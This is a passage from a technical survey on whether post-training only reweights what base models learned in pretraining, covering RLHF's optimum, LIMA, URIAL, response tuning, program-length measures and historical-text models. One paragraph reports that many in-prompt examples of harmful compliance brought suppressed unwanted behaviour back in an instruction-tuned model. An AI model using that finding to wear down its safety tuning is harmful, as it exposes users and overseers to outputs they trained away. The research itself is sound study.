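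A simplified model shows why imitation shifts priors so readily. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) considers a model that mixes an old behaviour, with weight $w$, and a new one. If the two never produce the same output and the training data contain only the new one, the old behaviour adds $\log \frac{1}{1-w}$ to the loss, which is 0.69 at $w = 0.5$ and zero only at $w = 0$. Training therefore drives $w$ towards zero, even if the model represents both behaviours perfectly. The push towards zero is about as large as $w$ itself, so it fades as the old behaviour becomes rare, and tuning of ordinary length should leave some of that behaviour in place. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training examples show the old behaviour, $w$ settles at $\lambda$ instead.

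In the same model, training in the style of reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour, partly because Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan give it a target that includes a fixed share of that behaviour. A reward that heavily penalised the old behaviour would imply a target with very little of it. Small batches can also remove this protection. If the old behaviour has a weight of 1%, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing none of it. When that happens, the update works like training on new data alone.

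Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B by filling prompts with examples of unwanted behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests. The tuned model began with a lower fitted prior on this behaviour, but with enough examples it produced it, as the base model did. They conclude that instruction tuning changed the model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge of them.

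That conclusion depends on the Bayesian formula being the right one to fit, and two curves that contain no prior fit about as well. Across seven tuned models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law. Whichever formula is right, enough examples did bring the unwanted responses back.

### The response prior and the RLHF optimum

For the response prior there is an exact formula. RLHF maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible result. Fix a prompt $x$, add a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y \mid x)$ to zero:

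$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

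*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. The paper shows that maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising a KL divergence from that posterior, which is a standard way to approximate Bayesian inference.

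A weak penalty can turn a slight majority preference among labellers into near certainty in the model's answers. Suppose the starting model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the reward model scores the second 0.2 higher. On the reward model's scale, that gap means labellers prefer the second answer only 55% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the second answer's probability rises to about 45%. At $\beta = 0.1$, where the reward counts ten times as much, it rises to 83%, and at $\beta = 0.02$ to over 99.9%.

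Without a penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty for Olmo 3, so the formula doesn't describe the target of that training. How far the model moves depends on when training stops. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats stopping at a set divergence as an implicit penalty, but says the Bayesian result probably doesn't formally hold in that case.

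How training reaches the optimum can matter too. Developers sometimes run RLHF in rounds and measure the penalty in each round from the latest model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ such rounds have the same optimum as one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ would therefore bring the second answer to 83%. In experiments, both approaches led to similar scores from the reward model, but the rounds achieved a significantly higher true reward, a difference the formula does not account for.

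What the formula implies about pretraining also depends on the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*, whose method aims at the same optimum, that the starting model is normally the instruction-tuned model. The base model's response prior appears directly in the formula only when reinforcement learning starts from the base model. Otherwise, instruction tuning has already changed the probabilities, and this derivation does not show how.

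### Where the two priors meet

A base model's response probabilities reflect its uncertainty about the task. After "Translate this sentence into French", it assigns some probability to translations and some to further exercises. If a reward depends only on which of these a response is, reweighting the responses is equivalent to reweighting the tasks. If the reward also favours good translations over clumsy ones, it changes the relative probabilities of different translations, which users will probably experience as better translation.

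The two accounts differ most in what they predict across prompts. The RLHF optimum applies to one prompt at a time, so it gives no reason why training on short questions should affect a prompt with 100 demonstrations. A task prior is supposed to carry over between prompts, so it predicts how many demonstrations would outweigh the training. Arora and colleagues' finding that examples bring back suppressed behaviour is therefore evidence about task priors and does not follow from the RLHF formula.

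### What "only reweights" rules out

By the formula, a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Taken literally, this rules out almost no responses, because a language model's output layer gives every token some probability. Every finite response therefore has some too, unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the counterpart, that the optimum gives every option some probability if the starting model does.

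Rafailov and colleagues' results imply that, with the reward set to $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\big)$, any tuned model $\pi$ is the exact optimum for its starting model. Even a model that had learned a new language in post-training would count as a reweighting of its starting model. The claim that tuning only reweights the starting model is therefore empty unless it also limits the weights.

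A checker that returns 0 or 1, combined with a penalty, sets such a limit. The odds of a correct response against a wrong one can then grow by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. If correct responses start with a total probability of one in a billion, they end up at about 0.002% when $\beta = 0.1$. By the same formula, they become nearly certain when $\beta = 0.02$.

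Actual training would probably never get there, because it learns only from responses that it samples. In a million attempts at the problem, the chance of sampling even one correct response would be about one in a thousand. In this respect, training can do less in practice than the formula allows.

Training also does more than the formula describes. The formula adjusts each response to each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so an update that favours one response alters others. This can be useful, as when InstructGPT followed instructions in languages that were rare in its training. It can also do harm, as when DPO lowered the favoured task's probabilities, which would rise at the optimum. Korbak and colleagues also note that the exact posterior may be a distribution that no setting of the network's weights can represent. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan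 find that reinforcement learning barely disturbs the content of an old behaviour that is very different from the new one, but their two behaviours have separate parameters for their content, which a transformer lacks. So even if the intended change is a pure reweighting, training may alter the model's knowledge.

### Whether language models follow Bayes' rule

A further weakness of the task prior is that a language model need not contain one. In small controlled settings, transformers come very close to exact Bayesian inference. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports errors of 0.0001 to 0.001 bits on problems where the correct posterior is known and memorisation is impossible. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) finds a similarly close match on synthetic regression problems after enough pretraining. Even then, the network does not contain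 an explicit list of priors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the inference "amortized" because pretraining teaches the network a reusable rule for going from prompt to prediction.

Large general-purpose models fit the theory less well. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a condition that any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data doesn't matter. If a model generates more data points and adds them to the prompt, its predictions should stay the same on average, since it has learned nothing new. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all failed in at least some settings, with predictions drifting as the generated sequences grew longer.

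*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions, which Llama 3.1 8B answered over and over in one sequence. The model's probabilities drifted for about the first five answers, the steps that matter most for a few-shot prompt, and then settled. The researchers acknowledge that settling is necessary for Bayesian behaviour but doesn't establish it.

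Models trained to reason can apply Bayes' rule explicitly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a prior, a description of how some experiments work, and the experiments' results, then asked for the updated probabilities. The models' answers were far off without reasoning, but recent models that reasoned first were nearly exact on problems with a closed-form solution. This tests calculation with stated numbers, so it doesn't show how a model settles on a task when it reads a prompt.

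Filbry and colleagues also found that asking a model for its probabilities is an unreliable way to discover its priors. When they asked about related events in separate conversations, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the cases for almost every model and type of check. When they asked within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers contradicted one another in only 10% of cases. Researchers therefore have to estimate a task prior from behaviour over many prompts, as Arora and colleagues did. "Tuning changed only the prior" then means that one parameter of a fitted curve changed and the others did not. A different curve might divide the same change among its parameters differently.

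## The view that training brings out abilities already present

The claim that tuning only reweights a model's responses can't be wrong unless something limits the reweighting. The superficial alignment hypothesis supplies a limit. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. ("Alignment" here means turning a base model into an assistant.)

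The argument for this view is that a base model becomes a competent assistant after training that adds very little new information, far too little to contain what the assistant then knows and does. Similarly, someone who writes good French after reading three sample letters must have known French already, because nobody could learn it from three letters. The strength of the argument depends on how little information is enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

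### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tuned LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 instruction–response pairs, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant. They did not use preference training.

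Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google's Bard's in 58%, and DaVinci003's in 65%. OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. This last comparison is the most informative because the commercial assistants had different base models.

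Zhou and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, but ChatGPT's ratings of its answers stayed flat. Filtering the examples for quality and style, while keeping their number at 2,000, raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had more than one turn, and the model failed at 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues to the training set and tuned the base model again. The new version failed at 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. It's hard to believe that 30 dialogues taught the model how conversations work. Still, ten conversations is a small test, and the researchers graded the replies themselves.

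As with InstructGPT, human preference doesn't measure ability directly, so a model could do well on parenting advice and recipes and still be bad at long calculations. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less dependable than commercial products. They graded 50 of its answers and found that 25 were excellent and 6 didn't do what the prompt required.

### A prompt in place of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models token by token. They had the tuned model write an answer, always taking its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same text up to that point and checked how it ranked the tuned model's token. Across 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

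In the three pairs of models tested, only 5–7% of the tuned model's choices fell outside the base model's top three. These were mostly words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", which set a tone or begin a refusal. The two models differed most near the start of an answer. In an answer about a dog breed, their choices matched on "Chihuahua" and on the dog's weight and length.

The count makes the base model look closer to the tuned model than it is, because at every position the base model reads an opening that the tuned model wrote. After "Thank you for asking! The", the most likely continuation is an answer. Agreement at 77.7% of positions also still leaves about 22 disagreements in an answer of 100 tokens. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves,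 yet working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

Lin and colleagues therefore also tested whether a prompt could supply the opening. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens before every request: a description of a helpful and careful assistant, then three example requests with answers. They wrote the answers in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly restatement of the question, a numbered list and a closing summary. GPT-4 scored the output on 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT scored its safety on 200 harmful ones. The average scores, out of 5, were as follows.

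| Base model | Untuned, simple template | Untuned, URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For the two stronger base models, a fixed prompt did slightly better than the developer's tuning. Style accounts for some of this. Plainly written examples raised Llama 2 7B only to 3.18, and the judges came from the same company as the assistant whose style the URIAL prompt imitates. But the factual accuracy score also rose, from 3.14 with the simple template to 4.16 with URIAL.

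The untuned models remained weak at coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues say such tasks may still need tuning. URIAL also shows the model what to do, so it does not explain how a model could come to follow a description alone.

### Training that never shows an instruction

Hewitt and colleagues replaced each instruction in the LIMA instruction-tuning examples with an empty string and trained a model on the responses alone. They call this response tuning. The model practises writing recipes and letters, but the training data doesn't include the requests they answer.

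They then compared each model with one that had ordinary instruction tuning on the same examples. A language model judged which answer was better, with a correction for length, so 50% would mean that the two models were equally good. Response tuning got most of the way there. Hewitt and colleagues also tried some stranger changes to the base model:

| Change to the base model | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
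| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Tuning on responses alone | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Tuning on school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Tuning on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Tuning on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Tuning on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Tuning on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no tuning | 24.4% | not tested |

Response tuning could work if the base model already matches responses to instructions but considers all proper responses unlikely. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe it gives such recipes a probability of 0.1%, answers to other questions 0.001%, and further requests nearly all the rest. Training that makes every kind of answer 10,000 times as likely relative to further requests would bring tiramisu recipes to about 90%, without teaching the model anything about tiramisu. (These numbers are invented.)

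Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. The Llama 2 base model did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo the rates were 74.5% and 74.3%. The test is lenient because the right response usually shares its subject with the instruction, but tuning evidently didn't improve either model's score.

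The result also does not depend on responses that restate the question. Fewer than 10% of the LIMA responses begin by restating it, and when Hewitt and colleagues removed the restatements, response-tuned OLMo still won 43.3% of comparisons.

In the single-task experiments, the training data contain instructions of only one kind. A model tuned on only 571 poems will still write a biography when someone asks for one. The training data do affect the output slightly. For example, the model tuned on school mathematics answers a question about US state names in ordinary prose, then adds the symbols that end every solution in its training set. The model tuned on chess is the exception and replies to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chess openings are so predictable that the model learns to produce them regardless of the prompt.

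The hand-written rules involve no training. At each step, a program multiplies the base model's probability for every token by a factor. One rule makes the response steadily more likely to end as it gets longer. Another lowers the probability of any token already in the response. The third changes the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts, for example making "I" and "should" less likely, because the base model often began mistaken refusals with such words. Dropping any one rule cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

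None of these rules refers to the request, so whatever connects the answer to the request must come from the base model. The improvement also shows that the base model's win rate was only 2.4% largely because of rambling, repetition and false refusals, which would spoil an answer however much the model knew. But even with the rules, the model wins only 24% of comparisons. Hewitt and colleagues print three sample answers and consider only one, on how to play kickball, really good.

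### Counting the information in bits

Training examples, prompts and rules are hard to compare with one another. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on one scale by asking how long a computer program has to be to do a task. They define a task $T$ by the inputs that may come up, how likely each one is, and a function that scores the outputs. The complexity of the task at level $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program whose average score is at least $\delta$:

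$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

Take GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words, with $\delta$ at 90%. The program must be able to read English, plan a solution and calculate, so even the shortest one is presumably very long. Now let the program use a language model with weights $\theta$, which don't count towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

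The hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, the shortest program for the task is long without the pretrained model and short with it. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length rather than setting a threshold for "short".

No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper bound. They built programs in three ways:

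- **Prompting.** The program stores a few examples, in some cases with a description of the task, and puts them before each question.
- **Training on a subset.** The program stores some training data, tunes the model on them when it runs, and then answers.
- **Adapters.** The program stores a small set of extra weights, trained in advance, and adds them to the model.

A program's length includes the script and everything it stores, but not Python or its libraries. Stored text adds little to the length because the program uses the language model to compress it, and tokens to which the model assigns a higher probability take fewer bits. Prompting mostly gave the best short programs, training on a subset the best medium-length ones, and adapters the best long ones.

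The base models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and Olmo 3 in two sizes. On their own, they scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, or about 90 words of plain English) raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%. If this was a prompting program, its script took up 3,704 of those bits, leaving only about 650 for the stored examples. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise constraints, the models needed larger programs to reach their best scores, at slightly over $10^7$ bits (1.25 megabytes).

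These short programs are strong evidence that the ability was mostly in the base model, since 545 bytes can't hold English and arithmetic. A low complexity means that the base model lacks little information, but that information could be a method, such as the steps of long division, rather than a style. The formal version of the view has in effect dropped Zhou and colleagues' claim that later training teaches formats. It is compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that scores keep rising with more tuning data, and it rejects Chen and colleagues' narrower test, which counts only what retraining a model's output layer can bring out.

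Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared the same models at different stages of training. The best program they found scored 1.1% on GSM8K with a randomly initialised 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 and 67.6% with the pretrained version. With the pretrained SmolLM3, the score levelled off at 58.4%, but only when programs reached about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. With the post-trained SmolLM3, program length made little difference beyond $10^4$ bits, and the best score was 82.8%. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training allows much shorter programs to reach it.

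The drop from $5 \times 10^{10}$ to $10^4$ bits probably overstates what post-training did. Three billion weights at 16 bits each come to about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, so the longest program appears to have stored a complete set of retrained weights. A program of that size could ignore the pretrained model, so its length is not evidence of what the model contains. The GSM8K training data take up only about $3 \times 10^7$ bits, and a program that stored them and repeated the training might perform as well. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, the program length before post-training was $5 \times 10^6$ bits, which suggests a reduction of several hundredfold.

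Even that reduction may not come from general post-training. The post-training data for both model families included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so the finished models had already been trained on tasks like those in the tests. The comparison also seems to start at the end of the first pretraining stage, so it includes the effects of midtraining, which used 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3.

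The rise in the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8%, fits the hypothesis less well. If post-training had only made an existing ability easier to reach, a program that stores little information should be able to get the pretrained model to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't find one, but their results are upper bounds, so one may still exist.

### Whether base models had already seen the lesson

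Instruction data in pretraining could also explain all this evidence. Recent web text contains chatbot transcripts, and many developers add instruction data before post-training begins. If a base model has already had a kind of instruction tuning, 1,000 examples or 545 bytes need only bring out what it learned then. The abilities would still come from "pretraining", but only because developers count this earlier instruction tuning as part of it.

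Early models are evidence against part of this objection. OpenAI had pretrained GPT-3 by 2020, before transcripts from ChatGPT and its successors could have spread across the web, and could still tune it to follow instructions. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo in their experiments because its developers had not intentionally put instruction data into its pretraining. Response tuning worked as well on OLMo as on Llama 2. The base models in the GSM8K measurements come from before midtraining, the stage at which Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data to Olmo 3. That data therefore can't explain the short programs, though chat transcripts in ordinary web pages still might.

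A cleaner test is to pretrain only on text from before chatbots. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) tuned a series of small models from *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), each pretrained only on text available by a different cutoff date. They used the same tuning data for every model, after removing anything that depended on knowledge from after 1999. The 1999 model won 12.6% of comparisons against a chat model of similar size trained on 31 times as much text, while the 2010 model won 16.2% and the 2024 model 16.8%.

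The 2024 model is ahead of the 2010 model by only 0.6 percentage points. The gap should be much larger if tuning worked because of chatbot transcripts in recent text. The experiment therefore shows that old text is a good enough foundation for instruction tuning, but it doesn't show that a little tuning is enough, because the tuning set had about 425,000 pairs.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, went further back and pretrained a model of 13 billion weights on English text from before 1931. For instruction tuning, they made instruction-response pairs from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then used DPO with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of tuning used conversations between talkie and another Claude model. The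 training after pretraining brought in modern habits; for example, an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after reinforcement learning.

The closest thing to LIMA on old text is TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pretrained a 7-billion-weight model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, then tuned one version on 1,030 examples. Claude wrote most of the instructions, but the responses could contain only words from the historical passages they came from, plus common function words such as "the". The researchers compared this version with GPT-1900, a smaller historical model tuned on free-form answers from a modern language model. On 376 requests that a person of the period could have answered, GPT-4o-mini preferred the TypewriterLM version 46.5% of the time. It preferred a version tuned on 287,860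 pairs to GPT-1900 42.0% of the time, so the much larger set brought no gain on this measure.

The results were different for precise constraints, as they had been in the bit counts. On the IFEval prompts that suited a historical model, the TypewriterLM version tuned on 1,030 examples did significantly worse than talkie on every measure, while the version tuned on 287,860 pairs was level with talkie on three of the four. Talkie is nearly twice as large as TypewriterLM, but the two TypewriterLM versions share a base model, so the difference between them is probably due to the amount of tuning.

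Luo and colleagues also asked about 576 historical events from before the cutoff and counted answers that gave correct information beyond what was in the question. The base model gave such answers for 6.1% of events, and the version tuned on 1,030 examples did so for 20.5%. The examples are unlikely to have covered many of the additional 80 or so events, so in this case tuning does seem to have brought out knowledge that was already there.

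Some later text got past the cutoff. One version of TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which Luo and colleagues traced to a later volume of an official series that began in 1882. But such leaks were rare, and the two they traced came from government publications, not chats. A more serious limitation is that these models are weak. The TypewriterLM base model scored 27.9% on the harder of two sets of school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%. The historical models therefore answer much of the objection for ordinary requests, but they can't show whether a few hundred bytes would bring out mathematical reasoning in a model that had never read a chat transcript.

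If abilities come from pretraining, a prompt shouldn't bring out a skill that the pretraining text never contained. Levine and colleagues tested this by giving models trained on pre-1931 text a set of Python problems, with other Python functions in the prompt as examples and 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than models with the same architecture trained on modern web text. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small edit of a function in the prompt. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Even that small edit goes beyond copying, though, and the success rate rose slowly as the models got larger.

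## The view that following instructions is in-context learning without the examples

A thousand training pairs can be enough to turn a base model into an assistant, but that doesn't explain how the assistant gets from a description to the right task. A base model needs demonstrations to start in-context learning. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Sheng Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that instruction tuning lets the model start the same process implicitly from a description.

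This view goes further than the superficial alignment hypothesis, which only concerns where abilities come from. If a tuned model is doing in-context learning without the examples, it should work the same way as a base model that has examples and fail wherever that base model fails.

### The argument from emergent abilities

Lu and colleagues were responding to reports of emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger models turn out to have, although the trend among the small ones gave no sign of them. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of this research, give the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Jumps like this could mean that large models acquire new powers of reasoning. Lu and colleagues' alternative goes roughly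 like this:

1. Large models show most of these abilities only when the prompt contains demonstrations.
2. What improves with size is therefore mainly the use of demonstrations, which is in-context learning.
3. Tuned models perform many of the same tasks from a description.
4. The simplest explanation is that tuning gives the model another way to start in-context learning, without adding any ability to reason.

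To support this, they tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks, separating the effects of demonstrations, instruction tuning and step-by-step prompting. Berti and colleagues report that, without demonstrations, the models did barely better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words.

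A low score without demonstrations is weak evidence that a base model lacks an ability, as GPT-3's Romanian translations showed. The argument also depends on what "in-context learning" means. If demonstrations only help a model recognise a task it already knows, the view is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis plus a mechanism. The view's distinctive prediction is that tuned models can do only what base models can do with examples.

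### Ninety tuned models

In January 2025, three of the same researchers published a test of that prediction. They tuned 90 models, starting from Mistral 7B and from Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. Their standard training set had 20,000 examples drawn from 37 of the 62 datasets behind FLAN. They compared five settings:

- a base model with no examples
- a base model with real examples from the task's training data
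- an ordinary instruction-tuned model with no examples
- a model tuned to write two examples of its own before answering
- a base model that receives those self-written examples

When the example-writing model is asked whether Jennifer or Lindsey feels unwell in a sentence, it first makes up two similar sentences about other people, with answers, and then answers the original question. If ordinary tuning teaches a model to fill in missing examples implicitly, a model that writes them out should perform about as well as an ordinarily tuned one, and its examples should also help the base model.

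Six of the 21 test datasets were unlike anything in the tuning data. Five came from BIG-bench, a large collection of unusual tests, and the sixth was the school mathematics set GSM8K, here with four answer choices. The scores below are averages over three tuning runs of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2.

| Task (score from guessing) | Base, no examples | Base, real examples | Tuned | Tuned to write examples | Base, self-written examples |
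| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social situations (33) | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 | 62.2 | 54.1 |
| School mathematics (25) | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 52.0 |
| Logical deduction (20) | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 | 22.2 | 21.2 |
| Strange Stories (50) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 50.2 | 45.5 | 39.8 |
| Tracking seven objects (14) | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.2 |
| Causal judgement (50) | 46.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 46.5 |

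The ordinary tuned model did slightly worse on all six tasks than the base model given real examples. The researchers concluded that base models given examples could solve every one of these tasks that tuned models could solve. They also found a statistically significant rank correlation between the two sets of scores across all the tasks, meaning that the two models tended to do well on the same tasks.

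The mathematics scores are the best evidence for the view. The base model scored 0.7% without examples, 58.2% with real ones and 52.0% with examples that a tuned model had made up from the question alone. The 0.7% is far below what guessing would score, so without examples the base model mostly wasn't choosing one of the options. The tuned model could therefore turn an unfamiliar kind of question into usable examples. The scores don't show whether an ordinary tuned model does anything similar internally.

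The evidence for a ceiling is weaker. It comes from the last three tasks in the table, where both models scored about as well as guessing. A shared ceiling would produce that result, but so would giving hard tasks to two small models.

### What a correlation leaves open

Rank correlation compares the order of the tasks by score, not how high the scores are, so it can't show that one model is unable to outscore another. If tuning added 20 points to a model's score on every task, the rank correlation between the tuned and untuned scores would still be 1.

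The correlation isn't good evidence of a shared mechanism either, because some tasks are easier for almost any system. A model that guesses gets 50% on a two-way choice and 14% on a seven-way choice. In the published averages for the 13-billion-weight model, the tuned model's scores have a rank correlation of about 0.68 with the base model's scores when it is given real examples. The correlation is still about 0.46 when the base model is given no examples, even though it then scores close to or below chance on every multiple-choice task. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the tasks and how the researchers scored them. To find out whether two ways of prompting use the same mechanism, researchers have to look inside the model, for instance at which attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) it uses for each.

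The same tables also contain a counterexample to a general ceiling. In QNLI, a model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and guessing scores 50%. With real examples, the 13-billion-weight base model scored 51.5%. After tuning on a mixture that left out every natural language inference dataset, it scored 66.3% with no examples. The scores of the other base models also rose, from 52.3% to 59.4% for the smaller Llama 2 and from 50.8% to 60.4% for Mistral.

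The ceiling could still hold if more or better examples would have helped the base model. That may be true, since the researchers limited the example-writing models to two examples. But the ceiling then depends on the best prompt anyone could write, so nobody has measured it.

When the tuning data did include a task, the gap was much larger. On SNLI, another inference dataset, the tuned model scored 80.7% and the base model with real examples scored 37.0% (guessing gives 33%). The example-writing model scored 87.3%, but the base model scored only 35.9% when given its examples. What the example-writing model had learned about inference was evidently in its weights, and the base model didn't learn it from the examples.

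The researchers allow for this by saying that the tuning data also influence what a model can do. They tested this influence by tuning models on four mixtures, each closer to QNLI than the one before. The average score was 54.3% after tuning on text-writing tasks alone, 66.3% with other language-understanding tasks added, 68.0% with a different inference dataset as well, and 74.4% with QNLI itself in place of that dataset. They report that the trend wasn't statistically significant and suggest that they tested too few tasks. The trend is plausible, but it weakens the claim, because hardly anyone would deny that a tuned model is limited by everything it has trained on, in pretraining and tuning combined.

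### Harder prompts and neutral labels

The researchers also checked whether tuned and base models respond alike when the prompt changes. They had ChatGPT rewrite the prompt for the social-situations test in increasingly pompous English, ending with "For your profound intellectual consideration and meticulous scrutiny". They reasoned that if the tuned models didn't get worse in a similar way to the base models, the two might be working differently.

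Both models did get worse, but not at the same rate. The first rewrite lowered the score of the base model with examples from 63.7% to 52.3%, while the tuned model's score rose slightly, from 61.1% to 62.2%. By the sixth rewrite, the base model scored 48.0% and the tuned model 52.8%. The researchers count this as confirming the correlation, though by their own reasoning it could equally suggest a difference. With the prompt in Scottish Gaelic, every model scored about the same as guessing, which probably shows only that none of them could read much Gaelic.

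Another check replaced informative labels such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2". The researchers report that this hurt both kinds of model, as they would expect if both rely on word meanings learned in pretraining. The full results are more mixed. The base model with real examples got worse on 12 of 19 tasks and better on 6, while the example-writing model got worse on 11 and better on 8. On school mathematics, the base model fell from 57.9% to 45.8%, but the example-writing model rose from 49.4% to 55.0%.

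Some low scores also reflect grading problems, so they don't prove that the model couldn't find the answers. Tuned Mistral scored 1.9% on the mathematics problems. In one published answer, it gives the correct option, 48, and then continues with endless arithmetic. In another, it marks one option with a tick and the other with a cross. The researchers acknowledge that such answers were hard to score.

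İrsoy and colleagues found a trade-off between learning from examples and following instructions, which also makes it doubtful that the two are the same ability. If they were one ability with different triggers, we would expect them to improve together. They could still share much of the same mechanism, with tuning changing how readily each kind of prompt activates it.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* reports that on GSM8K, base models that reasoned step by step without examples beat their tuned versions, by as much as 32.67% for Llama 3 70B. The tuned models caught up only when given examples. Lu and colleagues' account predicts nearly the reverse, because tuning should have made examples less necessary. But the examples may only have helped with answer format, as in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

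### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

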